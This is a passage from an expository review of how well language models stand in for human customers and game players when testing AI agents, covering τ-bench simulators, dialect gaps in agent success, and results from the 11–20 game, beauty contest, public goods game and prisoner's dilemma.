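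A tester who picks a simulator by this index may not get the one that gives the best estimate of how often an agent will succeed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the outcome calibration error was 8.1 points, as low as the error between one group of people and another, but its index was only 60.3 because it wrote so little like a person. GPT-5.1 scored higher on the index, at 73.5, but its error was 17.2 points. The index also compares averages, so a simulator that played the same average customer in every conversation could score well, even though variety among customers is part of what makes the work hard.

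Other studies also indicate that a simulator that sounds human does not necessarily produce the right score. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), a study of contact centres, raters judging realism preferred real conversations to ones simulated with Qwen2.5 only 59% of the time. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the human sessions from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. When three general-purpose models without added personas simulated the users, the agent's success rate differed from that figure by 9, 21 and 21 percentage points. Several established methods for making simulators more human made them harder to tell from people, but also made their outcomes match people's less closely.

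Zhou and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried to fix the problem with a prompt. On 50 of the tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words that fall in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
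| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Outcome calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and held back more, as intended. But it also became twice as hesitant as people, and it showed less emotion when told to show frustration. The index fell by six points and the outcome calibration error rose by 11. A tester can therefore bring several habits closer to people's and still get a worse estimate of the agent's success, although a test of one prompt on one model doesn't show that prompting must fail.

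### Changing the simulator and changing the difficulty

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model simulating the customer. GPT-4o, the agent, attempted all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four customer models. It succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the other two in between. Success rates also varied between runs with the same customer model, with a standard deviation of more than three points for each of these two models, so the true difference may be smaller than nine points.

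Even so, the swing is large compared with the leads developers advertise. In September 2026, *XYEval* (2026) reported retail scores on τ²-bench between 81% and 90% for five recent models. If the choice of simulator affects these agents' scores as much as it affected GPT-4o's, two laboratories using different simulators could rank the same agents differently even if neither made a mistake.

Seshadri and colleagues then had about 360 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria talk to the same agent. Each person attempted four retail tasks from a pool of 18. The researchers removed names and personality cues, such as being sad or brief, from the instructions. To choose the 18 tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and took three tasks from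 each level.

The simulated success rate on these tasks is 50% by design, since the levels run evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, so simulation inflated the average by only five points. The outcome calibration error is much larger, at 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions at different levels partly cancel in the average. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated customers underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones.

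The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated conversations and 24% of the human ones, and the customer alone in 40% and 62%, respectively. Human customers misunderstood things or did only part of what the instruction asked. A developer who reads only simulated failures will therefore spend time on the agent's execution errors and may overlook how badly it handles confused customers.

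### Do simulated customers really underrate agents on hard tasks?

A simpler explanation, regression to the mean, accounts for at least part of the result for the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated score. If the agent would succeed on a task 20% of the time in the long run with the simulated customer, the chance that all five runs fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The 0% level therefore includes some tasks that the agent can sometimes do but happened to fail five times. The agent would do better on those tasks in a second set of runs, even with the same simulated customer.

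The success rates that Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o on retail tasks, for one try and for eight in a row, allow a rough estimate of its size. Assume that the true success rates of the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.92 and 0.58, this curve gives 61% for one try and 24% for eight in a row, which fits their results. For a task that succeeded k times out of five, the expected true rate is then

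(0.92 + k) / (0.92 + 0.58 + 5).

The formula gives 14% for k = 0, so almost half of the 31-point gap on the hardest tasks would appear even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like people. For k = 3 it gives 60%, so regression to the mean explains none of the 21-point overestimate on moderately difficult tasks.

Both gaps are uncertain, though, because each is based on three tasks, and tasks with the same result in five runs can have quite different true rates. On the fitted curve, the average true rate of three such tasks has a standard error of about seven points at the 0% level and ten at the 60% level. The remainder of each gap is therefore only about two standard errors, and these are the two largest of the six gaps. By the same calculation, a perfect simulator would show an average outcome calibration error of about 10 points in this design. Seshadri and colleagues measured a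 larger error, 15.1 points, but a good part of it could come from the sorting rather than the simulator.

They also told the simulated customer to be less polite, reran the 18 tasks five times and found that 11 moved to a different level. They take this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But on the fitted curve, about 11 would have moved even if they had rerun the tasks with the old prompt, so the new prompt may not explain the result.

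Zhou and colleagues sort tasks in a way that mostly avoids this problem. They define a task's difficulty as the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, each run three times, and divide the tasks into five bands. Over about 90 conversations, a task with a true success rate of 0.2 will practically never score zero. Some bias can remain because difficulty is still measured with simulators. If most of them misread an instruction in the same way, the task will fall in a hard band, and the agent will succeed more often with people who read it correctly than the band suggests.

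Their outcome calibration error also leaves out the sign of the difference, so it doesn't show whether simulated success rates are too low on hard tasks in particular. The claim that simulation underrates agents on hard tasks is therefore still open. A tester could easily check it by sorting the tasks by difficulty with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rate with another.

### Dialect, age and country

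Every group of people drew from the same 18 tasks at the same levels, so luck in sorting the tasks can't explain differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who said they mostly spoke Standard American English with Black Americans who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. They also compared age groups and, among people aged 18 to 34, countries. The simulated success rate is 50% in every row.

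| Customers | Success with people | Outcome calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
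| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. All of the average inflation in the American sample thus comes from the second group, which is half of the participants, and a different mix would change the figure. How far a shop can trust a simulated score therefore depends on who its customers are.

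The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). It grew with age, from 8 points among the youngest to 19 among the oldest, though the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. The researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so the study can't separate the effect of how people wrote from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

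Nothing obvious in the conversations explains the gap. The two American groups wrote messages of nearly the same length and used polite words about equally often. But the agent chose the right action and filled in the wrong details in 39% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25% for the other group. A simulator could match both groups on length and politeness without reproducing what made the agent fail.

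Telling the simulated customer where it comes from had mixed results. Its outcome calibration error for Indian participants fell by about 8 points when it was given an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, but its error for Kenyan participants rose by about 9 when it was given a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi. The researchers sorted the tasks again each time, so some of each change is probably due to chance.

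### What the human side of the comparison leaves out

The people in both studies were paid to play customers. A real customer knows what she wants without reading it from a panel, so some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blame on customers may come from participants who skimmed the instruction. This would make agents look worse than they are with real customers. Zhou and colleagues guarded against careless participants by having a language model grade every session and keeping only those that passed. In a check on 51 sessions, the grader rejected six that one of the researchers considered good. Such a filter can also remove the vague and distracted people that service agents deal with every day, which would make agents look better. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

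Participants with an assigned goal also cannot lose interest in it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this limit by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message. For customers who later bought, the simulated messages showed about as much interest as the real ones. For those who did not buy, 25% of the real messages resisted the sale, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Zhou and colleagues' study could not have revealed this error, because its human customers had also been told what to want. Companies with live services can also check simulation results on their own customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tries changes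 to its agent on simulated customers, then confirms them in live tests with real ones.

The benchmark's scoring is also flawed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In those tasks the right answer is often to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) found that doing nothing still passes some tasks in τ²-bench. Zhou and colleagues point out that people and simulators faced the same tasks, but this only partly protects the comparison, because the flaw's effect depends on how the customer behaves. If an annoyed person gives up on a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing, the agent gets full marks, while a patient simulated customer who keeps asking gives it more chances to do something wrong.

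Customers' judgments of success also differ from the software's ratings. In 71% of the human conversations that the software marked as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded, and in 33% of those it marked as successes, the participant reported failure or only partial success. Some of this difference is appropriate, because customers can't see the policy and will be pleased with a refund that the agent had no right to give. But an agent's τ-bench score with people still measures whether the database entries are correct, not whether customers are satisfied.

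Neither study can show whether simulated customers reverse the ranking of agents, because real people dealt with only one agent in each. *GAUGE* found that its 12 versions of an agent kept roughly the same order when the simulated customers became more difficult (a rank correlation of 0.83). However, some of those versions were deliberately broken and scored zero, which makes the order easy to preserve. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking. The results from people could also be used to correct the simulated scores statistically.

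## Guessing games: simulated players who all reason alike

A conversation with a customer has so many parts that it is hard to tell which difference between real customers and simulated ones changed the agent's score. In some laboratory games, all a player does is choose one number, so researchers can compare simulated choices with human ones and calculate what an agent would earn against each, using only records of how people played.

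### The 11–20 money request game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had economics students in Tel Aviv play a two-player game on a short form. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, without seeing the other's request, and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives another 20 shekels.

A cautious player asks for 20, the most she can be sure of. But if she expects the other player to ask for 20, she should ask for 19 and collect 39. If she expects 19, she should ask for 18, and so on. Level-k reasoning describes players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player ignores the other player and follows a simple rule, here asking for 20. A level-k player believes the other is at level k − 1 and makes the best reply, which is to ask for 20 − k. Each level leads to a different request,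 so a request suggests how many steps the player took.

Of the 108 students who played this version, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. The remaining 20% asked for 16 or less, and many of them said they had guessed. Most of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 explained their choice in steps. A typical reason for 18 was that many people would expect a majority to ask for 20 and would therefore ask for 19. The game's symmetric equilibrium predicts these choices badly. In it, half of all requests are for 15 or 16, but only 7% of the students asked for either.

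### What predictability costs

Against any population, a request for x below 20 earns on average

x + 20 × (share of the population that asks for x + 1).

Suppose every stand-in asks for 19. The best request is then 18, which always wins the bonus and earns 38. Only 12% of the students asked for 19, so against them a request for 18 earns an average of 18 + 20 × 0.12 = 20.4, barely more than the guaranteed 20 available to any player. The best request against the students is 17, which earns an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23.0. Against the stand-ins, a request for 17 never wins the bonus, so it earns 17.

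An agent that asks for 18 therefore beats one that asks for 17 by 21 shekels against the simulated players, but loses to it by 2.6 against people. Compared with people, the simulated players raise the first agent's score by 17.6 shekels and lower the second's by 6. With 108 students, the second agent's lead of 2.6 has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is probably real. The best request could still be 16, which earns 22.4 shekels against the students.

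Arad and Rubinstein gave other students two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17 plus any bonus, so asking for less than 19 costs nothing extra. The share of students asking for 19 rose in both, to 47% in the cycle version and 40% in the costless one. The table shows the average earnings from asking for 18 or 17.

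| Version | 18, if all stand-ins ask for 19 | 17, if all stand-ins ask for 19 | 18, against students | 17, against students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38 | 17 | 20.4 | 23.0 |
| Cycle | 38 | 17 | 27.4 | 21.4 |
| Costless | 37 | 17 | 25.0 | 21.2 |

In the two variants, the uniform stand-ins rank the requests correctly but exaggerate the gap between them. In the basic version, they mislead because most students reasoned further than the stand-ins did. A tester with only the stand-ins cannot tell which case applies.

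### Real models and the number 19

Language models can behave much like this invented population. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the basic game 1,000 times each in early 2024. The advanced models mostly requested 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception. Its requests varied even more than people's, but often because it had misread the rules. It picked 12, 15 or 16, mistaking that number for the highest request sure to make a profit. Varied requests alone are therefore not evidence that a simulated player resembles people.

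Gao and colleagues then tried most of the available remedies. They told the models to think step by step, to play like a human or to play rationally, and they translated the rules into Chinese, Spanish and German. These changes often altered the answers but seldom brought them closer to the human ones. Giving the models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 real Americans did not help either. Models shown three example answers largely copied them. Access to the original paper brought two GPT models' answers closer to the students', but the difference remained statistically significant. Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of human choices in experiments, gave varied answers that still did not match the human ones.

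The only successful attempt used GPT-4o with further training on a reconstruction of the 108 students' choices and reasons. Its answers were then statistically indistinguishable from the students'. This shows that a model can reproduce data it has learned, which is of little use to a tester who already has the human choices.

When Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the rules of the beauty contest, a famous guessing game, the models succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts. They almost always failed when asked for the rules of the 11–20 game. So a model that plays a famous game as people do may simply be repeating published results.

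### A population assembled from different reasoners

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, matched human choices much more closely by combining several kinds of simulated player. Without special instructions, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 plays. They wrote ten persona prompts, most of which told the model how many steps ahead to think, and calculated the mixture that best fitted the students' choices. Almost half the weight went to a player who varies between one and three steps, and a third of it to one who varies between zero and five. With this mixture, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human and simulated choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

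Manning and Horton showed that a good fit to one game proves little. They made ten deliberately useless personas, each of which always picked its own number from 11 to 20, and the right mixture matched the students' choices perfectly. In the cycle and costless versions, this mixture kept producing the same numbers while students changed theirs, and it did worse than plain GPT-4o. The mixture of reasoners adapted to the new rules and stayed much closer to people than plain GPT-4o did.

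They then drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320 new ones and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the mixture of reasoners gave the people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium play. This is strong evidence that the approach works for unfamiliar games of this type. But it only predicts what a crowd will do on its first try, and a stand-in for a person in a game of many rounds has to do more than that. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) applies a related method to hundreds of versions of the 11–20 game. Almost every participant made only one request, as the paper points out, so the data can describe types of choice but not individual people.

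The mixture works because a model can reason at a depth it would not use by default. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, told four recent models how many steps of reasoning their opponent would take, from zero to nine. In a modified 11–20 game, three of the models gave the correct reply about nine times out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so half the time and was otherwise nearly always within one step. People rarely go beyond three or four steps, so the difficulty in simulating them is getting the model to stop where people do, at a point that varies from person to person.

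### The same spread for a different reason

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22, and endless reasoning leads to the equilibrium, zero. In the original 1995 experiment, people's first guesses averaged 36.7. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites later work in which leading models guessed around 18. In a large group, the best guess is about 24 against those people but only 12 against those models. The models reasoned further than people here but less far than people in the basic 11–20 game, so a tester can't correct simulated players simply by making them all more or less sophisticated.

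Teo studied what makes simulated choices vary. He tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in six sizes up to 32 billion parameters. He also varied the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), the numerical precision, whether the model had gone through instruction training, and whether the prompt sounded neutral, cooperative or competitive, for a total of 360 combinations. In the beauty contest, each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation.

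On Teo's measure of relative spread, a single configuration scored 0.109 and people 0.200. When he pooled the guesses of different configurations, the spread rose to 0.179. A higher temperature does not have the same effect. The variance of choices in a population has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each type of player + variance between the types' averages.

Raising the temperature increases the variation within one type of player, because that player becomes more erratic. Mixing configurations adds variation between types, which is the source of much of the variety among people in level-k theory.

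The source of the variety matters even when the totals agree. Suppose that in one population, half the players always ask for 17 in the 11–20 game and half always ask for 19, while in another, every player tosses a coin between 17 and 19 each round. Both populations produce the same mix of choices in a single round. Over many rounds against a player from the first population, an agent can learn which number that player asks for and then ask for one less, earning 36 or 38 a round. Against a player from the second, the best it can do is ask for 18 and earn 28 on average. If real people are like the first population and the simulated players are like the second, the test will give too low a score to an agent that is good at reading opponents.

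### Contributions that never decline

Teo argues that pooling didn't make the simulated players reason as people do, and his second game gives the clearest evidence. In this public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 but earns the group 1.6 in total. People typically give about half their tokens at first and then less and less. In the data Teo used, from 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

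The models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. Averaged over all settings, they rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on the model's size. They fell in only a few configurations, all using the same small model with a competitive prompt, and by at most 0.63. The largest instruction-trained model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when Teo announced the final round, it kept giving its usual amount at all temperatures but one, while people cut their contributions somewhat. He concludes that a model recalls a level of cooperation associated with the kind of game and keeps to it, without revising its view of the others as the game unfolds.

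The experiment also allows another explanation. All four players in each simulated group were copies with the same settings, so there may have been no selfish player whose example could lower the others' contributions. The largest model can evidently respond to other players, because when Teo told it what the others would give on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token of theirs, roughly as people who match others do. A group that mixed selfish configurations with generous ones would help to separate the two explanations.

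Either way, such stand-ins would inflate an agent's earnings. Suppose its three companions each start by giving 10 tokens. If they decline at the human rate, they each give 5.9 on average over the ten rounds. If they stay at 10, the agent receives about 4.9 tokens more per round, whatever it does, as long as they don't react to it. Such stand-ins would also make comparisons between agents less informative, because an agent cannot show the useful skill of keeping a group's cooperation from collapsing when its companions never stop cooperating.

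These results come from one author's working draft and models that were old and fairly small by 2026. Teo mentions a benchmark in which larger models did stop cooperating in the last round. The failure of cooperation to decline may therefore not occur in the models testers now use.

### Which side finds the pattern first

Newer models can adjust to an opponent during a game, sometimes better than people can. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people at rock-paper-scissors, played for 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Every program had a weakness. Some followed a fixed pattern nine times out of ten, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others searched for habits in the opponent's play and countered them. The human data came from 411 people in an earlier experiment,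 and four models played each program 20 times under closely matched conditions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat the fixed patterns more often than people did, largely because they found the patterns sooner. People's win rates caught up later in the game. The open model GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to describe the difference. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites short computer programs to improve their score, which here was based on simplicity and how accurately they predicted a player's next move. The researchers ran the search separately for people and for each model, then compared the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best one. Every program learned which moves had worked and kept track of the opponent. The one for people counted how often the opponent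 had played each move. Those for the Gemini models counted how often each move followed each other move, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even larger table. These programs are hypotheses about average behaviour that fit the data well, but people and models may not decide this way.

Earlier models had been less adaptable. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six of them play rock-paper-scissors against two rule-following programs. Against the first, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead on average and people 2.0 ahead. Against the second, which changed its move after a win and kept it after a loss, people finished 6.4 wins ahead and the models 6.4 behind. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models used human-like rules of thumb but stuck to them more rigidly than people did.

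The two kinds of model bias test scores in opposite directions. A simulated player that finds patterns faster than people do will exploit a predictable agent sooner than people would, making the agent's score too low. A rigid simulated player can make the score too high, because the agent can exploit a pattern that people might not show.

People still had the advantage in a game with no chance to learn from earlier rounds. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, held tournaments in a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Each player submitted one plan, which played against every other plan. More than 200 people took part, and when several popular models joined them, people took all ten top places. The winning plan put 21 trips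 into each of two states, enough to win those states against anyone who had put a round 20 there. The models tended to submit simpler, more stereotyped plans. The human players were volunteers who had mostly found the contest through the researchers' online channels, and many had a background in mathematics, science or economics. The average person would therefore probably have done less well.

### People who know that they face a machine

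Guessing games can be used to test models without simulated people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that most earlier studies had models play one another, and instead tests models against records of human play in a beauty contest. The comparison is valid only if people would have picked the same numbers had they known that a model was playing.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested this with 72 students. In a three-player beauty contest with a £3 prize, the students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would share the prize.

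The students were wrong about the models, which both chose 50. The mistake did not hurt their chances of winning, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. If the tested agent plays well, the same belief could change who wins.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Every student played against people first and against models later, so some may have chosen lower numbers against models because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several other versions before making the choice against people. In those sessions, the difference in averages shrank to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros was about as large as before, but with only 54 students it fell just short of significance.

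In the Colonel Blotto tournaments, by contrast, people hardly changed their plans, even for the one in which models wrote half the opposing plans. This may be because someone who thinks her opponents are clever has an obvious response in the beauty contest, picking a lower number, but no obvious way to choose which states to visit in Colonel Blotto. The prizes were also modest, mostly signed copies of a popular-science book, so people had little reason to work out a second plan.

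Human participants may therefore also misrepresent the target population if the tester tells them the wrong thing about their opponent. If a shop's customers will know they are dealing with an AI, the participants in the AI's test should know it too. The results may not apply to an agent that people take for a human, and records of people playing each other may not show how either kind of agent would do.

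## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: how cooperative simulated players are

A player in a guessing game only has to predict the others. In the prisoner's dilemma she must also decide whether to give up a sure gain in the hope that the other player will do the same. Both choose at once whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used these payoffs, in points for the player choosing the row:

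| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Defect | 37 | 17 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In a single game, two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect and get 17 each, although they could have had 30 each.

Repetition can change this, because a player can punish a defection later. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that the other player uses a grim trigger, which means she cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The expected totals are

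cooperating throughout: 30 / (1 − δ)

defecting throughout: 37 + 17δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 0.35. Anwar and Georgalos set δ to 0.8, which makes cooperation worth 150 points and defection 105. But two players who expect each other to defect still do best by defecting. If the other player is either a grim trigger player or someone who always defects, starting with cooperation is better only when the chance of facing a grim trigger player is above 27%.

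People cooperate more when another round is more likely. In the human data that Zheng and colleagues used as a benchmark, people cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half and 38% when it was three quarters. The six models they tested also cooperated more when the game could continue, but they were more rigid than people, as in rock-paper-scissors.

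### People playing GPT-5.2

Between March and June 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British university laboratories play seven repeated games each. In three treatments, participants played with GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI. The model started every game with no memory of earlier ones. In the fourth treatment, participants played with each other and had a new partner for each game.

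| Partner | Free-form messages | Participants | Participants' cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

One exchange of messages raised cooperation with the model by 35 percentage points, and further exchanges added almost nothing. Participants who could send messages before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the model than with a person. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. It may not be due entirely to the partner, because the two treatments took place at different universities and the chat window was open for 120 seconds with the model but 40 with a person.

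In this experiment, people never played each other without messages, so we can't tell from it whether they would have cooperated more or less than 49% of the time. An earlier study with the same payoffs found 26% cooperation between people, but its players saw each other's moves through a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos point out that such errors make cooperation riskier whoever the partner is.

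They also estimated which of six strategies best described each group's choices. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects if they didn't. The two-round trigger responds to a defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperates again.

| Strategy | People with GPT-5.2, no messages | People with GPT-5.2, messages every round | People with people, messages every round | GPT-5.2, no messages | GPT-5.2, messages every round |
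|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 6% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 40% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 0% | 40% | 90% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 12% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 21% | 8% | 0% | 12% |
| Two-round trigger | 0% | 21% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

These shares are rough where cooperation is high, because every strategy except always defecting calls for the same move until someone defects. With messages every round, only 16% of the rounds with GPT-5.2 followed a defection. The contrast between the participants and the model is more reliable without messages. Two fifths of the participants then played as if they always defected, although their partner nearly always began by cooperating. Nine tenths of the model's play fits a single strategy.

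### GPT-5.2 as a substitute for a person

When messages were allowed, participants cooperated about as much with GPT-5.2 as with a human partner. GPT-5.2 would still be a poor replacement for a person in a test, because it rarely defects first, so the agent being tested would almost never have to deal with an unprovoked defection. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games without messages, and the participant defected first in 99.6% of those breakdowns.

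If the agent defected, the model would probably punish it for longer than a person would. In games without messages, GPT-5.2 punished defections for an average of 2.4 rounds, often until the game ended. People punished them for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds, depending on the treatment. An agent that occasionally defects by mistake could therefore score worse with the model than with people, even though the model is the more cooperative partner.

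GPT-5.2's messages differed from people's even more than its moves did. When it could write before every round, 80% of its messages stated a rule for how it would play, such as copying the other player's last move. Messages between people had a median length of two words, and only 3% stated a rule. A tested agent therefore learns the model's rule from its messages, whereas it would have to infer or guess a human partner's.

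Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. They present this as a finding about participants, but GPT-5.2 made about 97% of the threats in the relevant treatment, so the figure for threats mostly describes the model. Its threats may not have been bluffs, since players could make a new agreement in the chat after a defection.

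GPT-5.2 played openly as an AI, so the experiment shows its default behavior. A persona prompt telling it to act as a distrustful person might have changed its choices.

### Are models too cooperative?

The general claim that simulated players cooperate more than people goes back to early results. In one from 2023, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. Teo (2026) includes this result in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a review of fifteen studies, and concludes that the direction of the difference is strikingly consistent, in that models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people.

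The review's own evidence on cooperation is more mixed. Of its five entries on cooperation games, two report that models cooperate more than people. A third, *Nicer than Humans* by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people but Llama 3 cooperated less. A fourth had no human participants. The fifth is *Playing repeated games with large language models* by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, for which Teo records only that models do well in self-interested games and badly at coordination. He worked largely from abstracts, and the 65% and 37% are the only pair of cooperation rates he could extract.

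"More cooperative" and "closer to equilibrium" are also opposite errors in a single prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is to defect. This is a problem for Teo's explanation of the differences. He proposes that

human choice = classical solution + δ

model's choice = classical solution

where δ now stands for the effect of people's limited ability to calculate. He argues that models have no such term in famous games because they can retrieve the solution from their training text. But the prisoner's dilemma is about as famous as games get, and a model that retrieved its classical solution would have cooperated 0% of the time rather than 65%.

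How much simulated players cooperate appears to depend on the model. In an April 2026 survey, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were fairly similar in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Fourteen models cooperated more than the 37% that Affonso takes from a meta-analysis of one-shot games between people, and 11 cooperated less.

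| Model | Overall cooperation | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The comparison with people is loose. Affonso's rates pool four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with six other games, including one about whether to go to a crowded bar, and most models played them for ten rounds rather than one. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the nine leading models played only fixed strategies, facing each one once per game. Part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano could therefore come from the difference in opponents.

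That problem doesn't affect comparisons between generations of small models, which all faced the same kinds of opponent. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A tester who upgrades the model behind a simulated person may therefore replace a partner who cooperates half the time with one who almost never does, which would change the tested agent's score even if the agent stayed the same.
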